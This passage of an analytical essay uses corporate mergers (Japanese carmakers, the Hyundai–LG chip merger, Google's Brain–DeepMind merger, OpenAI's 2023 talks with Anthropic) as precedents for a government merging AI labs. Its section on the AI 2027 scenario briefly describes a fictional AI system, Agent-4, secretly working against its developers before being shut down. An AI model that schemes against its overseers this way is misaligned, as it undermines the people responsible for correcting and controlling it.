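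The threat of a merger may also have led Mazda, then called Toyo Kogyo, to develop the rotary engine, which uses a spinning triangular rotor in place of pistons. According to Ate Up With Motor's *RX-Rated*, rumours that MITI would leave only three or four carmakers helped persuade Mazda's president, Tsuneji Matsuda, that the company needed technology its rivals could not match. Mazda's *Opening a New Frontier with the Rotary Engine* gives the motive as survival in a competitive market and does not mention MITI. Unlike Honda, Mazda spent years on a hard technical problem, and its first rotary car went on sale in May 1967, far too late to have helped under the 1963 bill.

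After the bill failed, MITI relied on persuasion and loans. Its main success was the merger of Nissan and Prince. Prince had a good reputation for technology but a weak sales network, and by late 1964 it was in financial trouble after failing to win enough customers from Toyota and Nissan. Prince's bank first tried to arrange a merger with Mazda. In January 1965 MITI's minister, Yoshio Sakurauchi, flew to Nagoya to offer Prince to Toyota, which declined in March. Nissan accepted quickly because Prince would give it as wide a range of cars as Toyota.

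The merger took effect on 1 August 1966, with Nissan as the surviving company and Prince dissolved. Genther gives the stock ratio as 2.5 to 1, presumably 2.5 Prince shares for each Nissan share. The state's development bank lent Nissan 8 billion yen, about $22 million. Based on 1965 figures, the merged company had 31 percent of the passenger car market, just behind Toyota's 34 percent. Prince's engineering had made it worth buying, as von Braun's rockets had made his team worth transferring, but Nissan was the company that survived because of its money and dealers.

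Firms that could still stand alone were harder to merge. Hino and Daihatsu joined Toyota's group in 1966 and 1967 but remained separate companies. Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars, discussed merging into a third large carmaker. Fuji left in 1968, partly because it feared losing its independence to the much richer Mitsubishi, and Isuzu later withdrew for a similar reason. MITI then suggested having just two groups, built around Toyota and Nissan, which gave the smaller firms another reason to seek partners abroad. Mitsubishi went to Chrysler, Isuzu to General Motors and Mazda to Ford, although MITI had promoted mergers partly to keep American companies out.

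## The forced merger of two Korean chipmakers, 1998 to 1999

MITI could not make Japan's carmakers merge, but in 1998 the South Korean government had a stronger hold over its companies because they depended on loans from banks that the state largely controlled. It pressed two conglomerates, Hyundai and LG, to combine their memory-chip companies. Each wanted to run the merged company, and an American consultancy picked Hyundai. LG gave way after its banks stopped lending to it, and sold Hyundai its shares in its chip company for 2.56 trillion won, or about $2.15 billion. Two years later the merged company was in such trouble that it was negotiating a sale to an American competitor.

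This merger is the closest of the industrial precedents to a merger of AI labs. The two companies were near equals in an advanced technology and had to spend heavily on each new generation of it. Both parent groups also considered chips their most promising business.

### Two companies in debt

In late 1997 South Korea nearly ran out of foreign currency and had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. Reformers put much of the blame on the chaebol, family-run conglomerates that had borrowed to build competing factories in the same industries. In January 1998 President-elect Kim Dae-jung and the chaebol leaders agreed on principles of reform. On 3 September the conglomerates' association, the Federation of Korean Industries, announced a set of mergers and swaps known as the "Big Deal", which came to cover seven industries. One of the mergers was between Hyundai Electronics and LG Semicon.

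The government had to push the five largest groups to restructure. In December 1998 the financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission (금융감독위원회), observed in *5대그룹 구조조정 방안 확정을 위한 재계.정부.금융기관 합동간담회 개최* that these groups had more cash than smaller ones and so less reason to restructure voluntarily. But they also accounted for more than 30 percent of all bank loans, which gave the government a way to pressure them.

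Both chip companies mostly made DRAM, the working memory of computers. Samsung, also Korean, led the world market with 20.1 percent of sales in 1998.

| | Hyundai Electronics | LG Semicon |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, 1996 (trillion won) | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Chip sales, 1997 (trillion won) | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| Chip sales, 1998 (trillion won) | 2.53 | 2.13 |
| Share of world DRAM sales, 1998 | 12.4% | 8.4% |
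| Net loss, first half of 1998 (billion won) | 330 | 249 |

The sales figures come from *韓国半導体産業の発展とLG半導体の軌跡* (2005), a Japanese study of LG's chip business. They exaggerate Hyundai's growth in 1998, because the won had lost much of its value and most of the chips were exported. Hyundai's DRAM sales still rose 9.4 percent in dollars that year, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, while the world market shrank by nearly 30 percent. If officials had chosen by 1997 sales, LG would have been slightly ahead.

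### A judge, a deadline and a threat

The two groups agreed that one would own 70 percent of the merged company and manage it, and the other would own 30 percent. Neither wanted to be the smaller partner. They decided to let a foreign consultancy choose the majority owner, then argued about which consultancy to hire. In the autumn, according to Tech Monitor, the government threatened to punish them if they did not compromise.

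On 7 December the government, the banks and the five largest groups settled the terms in the Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998). The consultancy's assessment would decide by 25 December who managed the merged company. If the plan failed, the banks would stop lending to whichever company was responsible and call in its existing loans. The agreement did not list the assessment criteria, and the regulator added only that the side with the better result would take charge.

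The two companies agreed to accept Arthur D. Little, a consultancy based near Boston, as the judge. On 24 December it recommended that Hyundai get management control and 70 percent of the shares. Computable's *Banken weigeren kredietverlening aan tegenstribbelend LG Semicon* (1999) reported that LG Semicon's president, Koo Bon-joon, called the assessment distorted and unfair and announced a lawsuit. Tech Monitor reported that LG wanted a court in Massachusetts to annul the evaluation and award the company compensation for material and psychological damage.

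LG's creditors voted unanimously within about a week to freeze new loans to LG Semicon and discussed recalling existing ones. Tech Monitor described the sanctions as applying to the whole LG Group. LG then offered a compromise in which the banks would write off debt in return for 30 percent of the merged company, and the two groups would split the other 70 percent. Hyundai, which had already won, refused. The industry federation suggested merging over about three years, starting with a joint research company, so that each side could first earn back what it had spent on its current chips.

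LG's chairman, Koo Bon-moo, met President Kim on 6 January 1999 and gave in, agreeing to hand over LG's entire stake, although the original terms would have let it keep 30 percent. The president's spokesman said that Koo had been "tormented" over the decision. LG's official reason, according to Tech Monitor, was that it did not want to obstruct industrial restructuring. But LG had rejected a minority share throughout, and a complete sale at least brought in cash.

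The outside judge gave the government a neutral reason for choosing Hyundai, but LG complied only under pressure from the banks. A government choosing between AI labs, as South Korea's is now doing in a contest, could also struggle to make the loser comply. A losing lab could dispute the tests, and if it had enough revenue and foreign investors, a credit freeze might not be enough to make it accept the result.

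### Arguing over the price

After LG surrendered control, the two companies argued over money. When Arthur D. Little named Hyundai the winner, Hyundai had estimated that merging would be worth $6.2 billion over five years. LG now demanded half of that amount, $3.1 billion, on top of the value of its shares, which the journalist Newlands put at around $1 billion. This is the equal split from the earlier bargaining example, with Hyundai's own estimate used as the size of the gains. A lab that exaggerated the benefits of a merger to win control could likewise have to pay the other lab a share of the exaggerated amount.

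LG also wanted cash and job guarantees. By 12 January it had suspended talks until Hyundai agreed to both, according to Computable's *LG Semicon ligt toch weer dwars* (1999). At the end of the month LG was asking for up to 6 trillion won, and Hyundai would pay at most half that. The industry minister called in both companies' presidents but failed to get a settlement.

Hyundai and LG agreed in April on a price of $2.15 billion. LG received roughly $1.15 billion more than the earlier value of its shares, a premium equal to about 19 percent of the gains Hyundai had claimed. LG still did well, because the price was more than double Hyundai's original offer, according to Newlands. As part of the deal, LG also got Hyundai's 5.25 percent stake in Dacom, a telephone company LG wanted to control, and many observers thought the government had promised to relax the limits on LG's telecoms business.

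The companies signed the contract on 20 May, and LG transferred its shares on 7 July. The merged company opened on 14 October 1999, more than thirteen months after the first announcement and nearly ten after Arthur D. Little's report.

### What happened to the chips

Both companies kept developing new products while the choice was open. LG announced in late 1998 that it had finished a fifth version of its 64-megabit chip, the industry's main product at the time. It planned to start production in January, about half a year before its main competitors. Hyundai built a prototype of Rambus DRAM, a faster kind of memory, and planned to start producing it in the second quarter of 1999. According to Tech Monitor, each company had raised its output of 64-megabit chips to 15 million a month by the end of 1998, compared with Samsung's 17 million.

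The merger probably did little to cause this apparent race. Only sixteen weeks passed between the merger announcement and Arthur D. Little's finding, so the engineers must have started most of this work before they knew that anyone would judge it. The companies had another reason to hurry. The Auto Channel's *S&P* (1998), a statement by the rating agency Standard & Poor's, explained that to stay competitive in the world market, both had to keep capital spending high despite their losses. A new version of a chip fits more copies on each silicon wafer. Over the winter Korean producers cut the cost of a 64-megabit chip by at least a dollar, to about $7, and expected the fifth version to cut it to about $5. A company that skipped a version would have lost money on every chip, whether or not it merged.

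Some of the timing may still have been tactical. LG had a reason to announce its new chip before the consultants reported, and Hyundai had a reason to raise output during their review. But there is no evidence that either company brought forward a product or a factory to influence them.

There is also no clear sign that the prospect of a takeover made either company invest less. Both had stopped work on half-built British plants, Hyundai's in Scotland and LG's in Wales, but they did so at the end of 1997, months before anyone proposed the merger. LG did keep one valuable business out of the merger by transferring LG Semicon's flat-screen unit, which had sales of about 640 billion won in 1998, to its sister company LG Electronics in December of that year. An AI lab that expected to lose a merger contest might similarly move its best products or patents to another company under the same owners.

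The dispute did more damage to output than to research. By late January about 7,000 of LG Semicon's nearly 10,000 workers were on strike, and both of its Korean factories stood idle. The strikers wanted the merger cancelled or their jobs guaranteed for five to seven years. Analysts put the cost at $12.8 million a day, which looks too high, because LG's chip sales in 1998 averaged about $5 million a day. IBM's Korean branch was reportedly looking for other suppliers, and a Japanese newspaper reported that Hitachi would end its technology partnership with LG Semicon if Hyundai took over.

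As the memory market recovered, analysts suspected both companies of stalling in the hope that they would become profitable enough to avoid the merger. As their stand-alone value rose, the government became more likely to lose interest.

The merger contest therefore did little to speed up chip development and took up a lot of managers' time. It affected the frontier even less, because Samsung led the industry and was not part of the merger. If the American government merged the leading AI labs, no domestic rival like Samsung would be left to keep up the pace while the labs fought over the merger.

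### Joining the two companies

When Hyundai took over LG Semicon in July 1999, it predicted that the merger would speed up its research and bring out new products six to twelve months sooner, according to a statement published by SK hynix, as the company is now called. But the factories could not use the same designs at first. Tech Monitor reported that Hyundai would run them separately for about a year, until it could unify design and production.

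The finance ministry said that around 30 highly skilled research engineers left LG Semicon for foreign competitors between January, when the deal began to look likely, and April. Officials said that most of them did not want to work for Hyundai. The departures were a tiny fraction of the workforce and far below the losses at Houston Oil and Minerals, although a chipmaker may depend heavily on a few dozen researchers. The purchase contract, summarised in the European Commission's *Hyundai Electronics / LG Semicon* (1999), barred LG from making DRAM or hiring back managers for a period of less than three years, but it could not keep engineers from going abroad.

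To bridge the two cultures, Hyundai hired an outsider, Park Sang-ho, to run the chip business. He had worked at Hewlett-Packard and IBM. The combined workforce shrank from 17,987 people to about 16,000 by December 1999.

Debt was harder to deal with. LG Semicon had about $3.9 billion of debt, so Hyundai took on roughly $6 billion in debts and payments to buy a company with chip sales of less than $2 billion a year. The December agreement had required the merged company to bring its debt below 200 percent of its equity by the end of 1999. According to *韓国半導体産業の発展とLG半導体の軌跡*, the ratio started at 351 percent.

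World DRAM sales then fell from $31.6 billion in 2000 to $11.9 billion in 2001. The company separated from the Hyundai group, took the name Hynix and dropped to nineteenth place among the world's chipmakers, with 1.6 percent of the market. That share amounts to about $2.5 billion in sales, less than the roughly $2.9 billion of DRAM the two companies sold in 1998, before they merged. Long talks about a sale to Micron, the American memory maker, failed. The creditors exchanged debt for shares and controlled Hynix until the SK conglomerate bought it in 2012. The United States and the European Union treated help from state-backed lenders as a subsidy and imposed duties on Hynix's chips.

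Hyundai had therefore kept control of the merged chipmaker for about two years. LG put part of the money from the sale into telecoms and built up the flat-screen business it had kept out of the sale. Philips paid $1.6 billion for half of that business, which had sales of 2.2 trillion won by 2001. LG's leaders had fought hard against the merger, but it spared the company the worst year of the memory market.

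### Did the merger save the industry?

In December 1999 the industry ministry (산업자원부) announced in *7개업종에 대한 사업구조조정의 마무리* that the merged company had 23.5 percent of the world DRAM market, compared with 19.3 percent for the two companies in 1998. The comparison is unsound because the ministry measured the 1998 share by revenue and the 1999 share by the number of chips. The ministry also calculated that the merger had avoided $2.5 billion of duplicate spending on the next generation of factories, planned for 2002.

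The second claim is stronger. Only a few companies could afford factories for the larger 12-inch wafers, and two heavily indebted Korean firms would have struggled to build one each. According to the Japanese study, neither had good prospects of keeping up its investment, even without the 1997 crisis. If so, the crash of 2001 might have destroyed both companies, whereas the merged one survived it. But the saving would have come from one company building what two had planned, so the merger would also have reduced total investment in the next generation.

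The opposite argument is that the government loaded Hyundai with a second company's debts just before the worst downturn in the industry's history. Standard & Poor's had warned in September 1998 that the merged company would keep substantial excess capacity and need to spend heavily to move its plants to a common process. But Hyundai's debt was already 688 percent of its equity in 1997 and still 446 percent at the end of 1998, so it might have needed a rescue in 2001 even without buying LG Semicon. The merger probably made the crisis worse without being its only cause.

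The company's present success can't settle the question, because it comes from AI's demand for memory, 27 years after the merger and under an owner that had no part in it. Lee's *SK하이닉스 분기 매출 100조원 돌파…주주환원도 100조원 추진* (이, 2026) reports that SK hynix had record revenue of 104.6 trillion won and a record operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. Its July listing on the Nasdaq exchange, worth about $28 billion, was the largest ever by a foreign company in the United States, according to Lee's *SK하이닉스 10일 나스닥 ADR 상장…43조원 공모 HBM 투자 확대*.

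## Google's merger of its two AI labs and OpenAI's approach to Anthropic, 2023

In April 2023, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain, which it had built in-house, and DeepMind, a London start-up it had bought in 2014. Because Google already owned both, the merger required no consultancy, purchase price or threat from the banks. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the combined lab. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a smaller rival whose head, Dario Amodei, might have taken over. The merger with Anthropic did not happen. Neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have looked for a leader by comparing models.

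### Two labs with one owner

Brain and DeepMind had competed for Google's chips for years. Jeff Dean, Google's most senior AI researcher, helped direct work on the language models PaLM and PaLM 2, while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Dean recalled that the company was dividing its compute and best ideas between teams that hardly collaborated. Each lab also took credit for its own breakthroughs. Brain's included the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and DeepMind's included AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

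DeepMind also wanted independence. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis describes a three-year effort to leave Google, for which DeepMind sought a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman. Ynetnews' *AI wars* describes years of hostility between the labs, mostly over ethical oversight.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Google's split between two AI labs look wasteful. Google declared a "code red", and its own chatbot, Bard, could not keep up. Dean wrote a half-page memo calling it silly to split the effort. Hassabis later said that even Google lacked the compute for two frontier projects (Fortune, 2026). The labs had started building a joint model, Gemini, before they merged, according to The Decoder's *Gemini*.

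The labs' separate language models resemble the two flagship training runs in the earlier bargaining example, where a merged body needs only one. But there is no sign that either lab built its models to win the lead role in a merger, and both had enough reason to compete without a merger.

### Who got the posts

| Person | Background | Post after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
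| Koray Kavukcuoglu | DeepMind | Head of research and of a new scientific board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Google Brain | Research leader under Kavukcuoglu |
| Jeff Dean | Google Brain | Google's chief scientist |
| James Manyika | Google | Head of the remaining research groups |

DeepMind's people got most of the direct authority. In its announcement, Google described Dean's new post as a promotion. Dean would report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and lead the most important technical projects, beginning with Gemini. But *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the post took Dean out of management. In a note to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis said the new lab needed to work faster and simplify how it made decisions.

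Google did not explain why it preferred Hassabis. DeepMind had no clear technical lead in language models, where both labs trailed OpenAI. But Hassabis had run a lab devoted to general AI since 2010, and putting DeepMind under someone from Brain might have driven away people who had already tried to leave Google. He gained control of Brain's researchers and a claim on far more compute, but gave up much of the independence he had once sought.

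DeepMind supplied the managers, but Google's commercial priorities increasingly shaped the work. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer says that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". By April 2025 the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back some sensitive work on generative AI for six months so that competitors could not use it. The lab said it remained committed to publishing. If the embargo worked, it protected Google's position partly by slowing other labs, and that slowdown counts against the merger in any estimate of total progress.

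At first, Hassabis did not control how Google turned the lab's models into products. The Information called this a mistake, which Pichai corrected in October 2024 by moving the team behind the Gemini chatbot into Google DeepMind. The reorganisation therefore took at least eighteen months, even though both labs had the same owner and there was no dispute over price.

### Did the merger speed up Google's work?

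Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023, 230 days after announcing the merger. *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* (Albergotti, 2023) reported Google's claim that the model beat all others on 30 of 32 standard benchmarks, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4 had led. Three weeks earlier, *Google’s next-generation ‘Gemini’ AI model is reportedly delayed* (2023) had relayed a report that the launch would slip to early 2024. That report was partly right, since Google released smaller versions in December but did not release the largest one, which had earned those scores, to the public until February 2024, almost eleven months after GPT-4.

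Google's leaders have consistently said that the merger helped. Pichai promised it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and called the results incredible a year later in Google's *Building for our AI future*. In April 2026 Hassabis credited the lab's faster pace to Brain's compute, DeepMind's research culture and a return to working like a start-up, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Both men were judging their own decisions, and nobody can observe how Google would have done without the merger.

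A rough calculation makes the claim plausible. If the two labs had equal compute, then on Gan's assumption about returns, pooling it would have let them advance about 1.4 times as fast as either could alone. Over the seven and a half months before the launch, the merger would have saved time if reorganising set the labs back by less than about 2.2 months. The delay may well have been shorter than that, since the labs had begun to collaborate before the merger.

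Most of that gain, though, came from training one model instead of two, which Pichai could have ordered without merging the labs. The merger added one person with the authority to settle disputes about priorities. The gain also depended on the labs having duplicated each other's work. Labs pursuing different ideas would have lost something by combining their plans.

Google's later record shows how much harm a single set of priorities can do. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 3 went to the top of closely watched leaderboards in November 2025, and that OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By August 2026, however, Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, though it had begun training the next generation, Gemini 4. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's strongest released model now ranked behind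 those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. A DeepMind engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on chat and on protecting its search business while its rivals worked on coding. If Brain and DeepMind had still been separate, one of them might have prioritized coding, though with less compute.

### Who stayed and who left

Many of the people who built Gemini have left Google. Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer, four of its leaders, took part in the 2026 conversation about its origins. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, and Dean and Vinyals left in August to start a company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have now left.

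According to figures from the data firm Zeki, reported by Nolan, Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left. Of those who left in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

The merger probably explains only part of the departures. Staff also blamed high offers from rivals, burnout, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The worst staff losses came three years after the merger, and a lab that had stayed separate would have faced the same offers. But the move from open-ended research to products gave researchers one less reason to refuse them.

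Hassabis gave up daily control in August 2026. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Kavukcuoglu would run the lab and report to Pichai. Some engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The lab's head still comes from DeepMind's side of the merger, since Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in its early days. But Google could have changed Hassabis's role at any time during the little over three years he led the merged lab.

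### A weekend of talks at OpenAI

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Merger talks with Anthropic followed within two days. Much of what is known about them comes from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded.

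Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the director Helen Toner told the rest of the board about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday, and the directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what these were, and that the talks ended very quickly. Ownership may have been one obstacle, because Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had recently invested in Anthropic.

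The accounts differ on who started the talks. Palazzolo reported at the time in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei, and that the merger was part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. An approach from Anthropic would support the racing argument, because it would show a trailing lab trying to gain control, but an approach from the board would show only that the directors needed a chief executive.

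Sutskever and Toner also differ on how much support the merger with Anthropic had. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. At the trial in 2026, Lopatto reported from the courtroom, she confirmed that the board had discussed both the merger and making Amodei chief executive. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", which is weaker support than Sutskever remembered.

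Altman returned five days after his removal, following employee protests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded another AI company. Anthropic stayed independent and is now one of OpenAI's two strongest rivals. The jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the verdict did not settle who had proposed the merger.

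### Why a trailing lab could have supplied the leader

Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time. Its best model, Claude 2, was weaker than GPT-4, and it had fewer staff and customers. This didn't rule out Amodei, because OpenAI already had a leading model and the people who had built it, and its board needed someone to run the company. A merger would have kept OpenAI's stronger technology and put it under new management. The US government made a similar choice in 1958, when it built its civilian space programme around NACA, which had never launched a satellite, rather than the Army team that had just done so.

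Amodei was also a familiar candidate. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that he and his sister held senior posts at OpenAI until 2020. He had founded Anthropic after disagreements about safety, which could have appealed to directors who had just dismissed a chief executive they did not trust. Sutskever recalled that, the month before, Toner had published an article praising Anthropic.

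Earlier events at OpenAI also give some evidence that lab leaders value control. Sutskever claimed in a memo that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know the exact conditions. If the claim is right, the merger would have given Amodei more authority than he had sought before he left.

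The board lacked the staff's consent. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A board that thinks this way might accept a rival's leadership for the sake of safety, but employees with shares and friends in the company may not.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

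OpenAI had considered helping a rival long before that weekend. In its 2018 charter, it defined AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It warned that the final stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

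Anthropic would not have met this condition in November 2023 because it was behind OpenAI, and Sutskever's account of the talks does not mention the clause. The merger would still have had a similar result, putting OpenAI's resources under the leadership of a lab that emphasized safety more.

The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website at the end of 2025, after the company had restructured to raise money more easily. OpenAI seems unlikely to act on it. The charter names no outside referee, so OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close to AGI, ahead and safety-conscious. Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that AGI felt close, so a rival might already argue that the two-year condition applies. But when labs overtake one another within weeks, OpenAI can always expect to regain the lead and so deny that anyone else will get there first. Its investors would also object to giving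 up its customers, and a court might rule that an agreement to stop competing breaches antitrust law.

The promise could make labs hurry even if everyone believed it. Suppose OpenAI and one safety-conscious rival are level, and whichever comes close to AGI first normally wins 70 percent of the time. Coming close first then raises a lab's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent, a gain of 40 points. With the promise, a rival that came close first would be certain to win. Coming close first would then raise the rival's chance from 30 to 100 percent and OpenAI's from 0 to 70 percent, a gain of 70 points for each. Both labs would have more reason to race to that point, although the race would end there if the rival reached it first.

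The period after the trigger could be much safer. On Gan's assumption about returns, two equal labs that pooled their compute could use 25 percent of it for research and match the pace of a single lab using 50 percent of its own, leaving the rest of the pool for safety. The promise would also give rivals a reason to be careful beforehand, since OpenAI would not help a reckless lab. That incentive depends on how well OpenAI can judge a rival's safety, and whether it would do so honestly when finding the rival safe meant giving up the race.

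A more credible promise would set the test in advance, name an outside judge and state what the assisting lab's staff and investors would receive. Giving them a share of the money or authority would make coming second less damaging, so labs would have less reason to rush to the trigger. The loser might still refuse, as LG did at first after agreeing to let a consultancy choose the winner.

### What decided who led

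Ownership mattered most in Google's merger because Pichai could appoint Hassabis without winning a vote or paying compensation, and three years later could give the lab to someone else. ChatGPT determined the merger's timing, and Hassabis's record made him a credible choice, but a slightly better language model from Brain would probably not have changed the outcome.

Amodei became a candidate at OpenAI because the directors trusted him more than they trusted Altman and had a vacancy to fill that weekend. Technical standing mattered only as a minimum qualification, since the board would hardly have considered someone who had never run a serious AI lab. Neither episode gave anyone much reason to race for the lead role. At OpenAI there was no time to race, and Google's labs were already working together on Gemini when Pichai announced the merger.

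A government that ordered AI labs to merge without owning them would resemble OpenAI's board more than Google. It could name a chief executive but would struggle to keep researchers who preferred someone else. A lab leader who expected such a merger might therefore gain more from staff loyalty than from another month of technical progress.

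## The AI 2027 scenario and the effect of a merger on total progress

The most detailed published account of a government merging AI labs is the story *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, and the labs merge only in the more hopeful one. The five authors wrote that ending to show how people would most plausibly stay in control of AI, starting from a crisis described earlier in the story. They neither recommend it as a plan nor forecast that the labs will merge. Vice President JD Vance has read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

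### How the labs merge

AI 2027 uses a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. It assumes that OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. The company's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind by August 2027. In September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but staff find signs that it is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. In October the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

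In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 can speed up AI research only by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent is catching up, so in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. The United States has about 70 percent altogether, but the rest is in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to secure.

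*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) mentions two powers in the Act that might allow such a project. The government can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and the president can control the distribution of materials. In the AI Futures Project's story, however, the president also needs the rivals' consent. Their chief executives want to keep some power and have doubts about OpenBrain's safety record. They agree not to sue and accept token payments for their compute. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain.

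Those terms are hard to believe. When South Korea merged its chipmakers, LG agreed only after its banks stopped lending to it, and it still demanded half of the expected gains. In *AI 2027*, five companies give up what may be their most valuable business for almost nothing. The deal makes sense only if their executives value control far more than money, since they are in effect trading the shareholders' money for their own roles in the merged project. Even if the executives didn't sue, the shareholders could.

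The merger also gives OpenBrain's leaders much less control than they would have if their chief executive simply took over. OpenBrain supplies the organisation and the technology, but its leaders share authority with the people they beat. The Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, so if votes are equal, one seat carries between 5 and 10 percent of the total. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder to plot in secret.

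### Why no lab races for the lead role

None of the trailing companies tries to overtake OpenBrain in order to lead the merged project. In July 2027, when they realise that they are becoming uncompetitive, they push for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. OpenBrain does hurry, but to beat China and its American competitors in the market, and it has already slowed down by the time of the merger. The merger happens because the leader slows down, whereas in the racing argument labs speed up because they expect a merger.

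OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months explains part of this. In the earlier tournament example, a six-month lead cut the incentive for a small extra effort by 86 percent compared with an even race. A three-month lead would cut it by 39 percent and a nine-month lead by 99 percent. A company nine months behind OpenBrain therefore has almost nothing to gain from a little more effort, but one three months behind still has more than half the incentive.

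Calendar months also understate the gap once AI does much of the research. In July the trailing companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. During those six months, OpenBrain's AIs go from tripling the speed of its algorithmic research to multiplying it by ten. If each speed lasts until AI 2027 gives the next one, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in that time as unaided humans would make in about 28 months. The rivals' AIs also speed up their research, but by less.

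OpenBrain's lead also lets it slow down without risking its position. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 10 times for the system OpenBrain had in June and 25 times for the one it had in August. Switching to Safer-1 therefore sets the company back to roughly late July. In November, a rival six months behind would have a May-level system, well short of Safer-1, but a rival only three months behind would have an August-level system, slightly better than Safer-1. The president would then have to choose between the more careful company and the faster one. If OpenBrain's leaders expected the president to prefer speed, they would have a strong reason to keep Agent-4 running.

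Even with a shorter lead, the rivals might not have raced, because they have little warning. White House officials first draw up the compute transfer as a contingency plan in August, and the president carries it out in November. Even a company that heard about the plan immediately would have only three months to respond. It would also have less to fear from losing if it expected its chief executive to get a seat.

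But the assumed lead is the part of the scenario that least resembles today's industry, where the top labs overtake one another within weeks. The AI Futures Project seems to have moved away from this assumption. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, doesn't expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone for safety. If no lab has a comfortable lead, both the quiet merger and the slowdown before it become less likely.

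### What pooled compute is worth

The merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute. How much this speeds up its research depends on the research elasticity, which measures how strongly speed responds to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value in Gan's model, speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so the merged project works √2.5, or about 1.58, times as fast as OpenBrain did alone.

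Against this gain stands the time that the merger takes. Suppose that research stops for *h* months while the companies combine, and then runs at *v* times the old speed. After *T* months, counted from the start of the merger, the merged project has made *v*(*T* − *h*) months of progress at the old pace, while OpenBrain alone would have made *T*. The two are equal when

*T* = *vh* / (*v* − 1).

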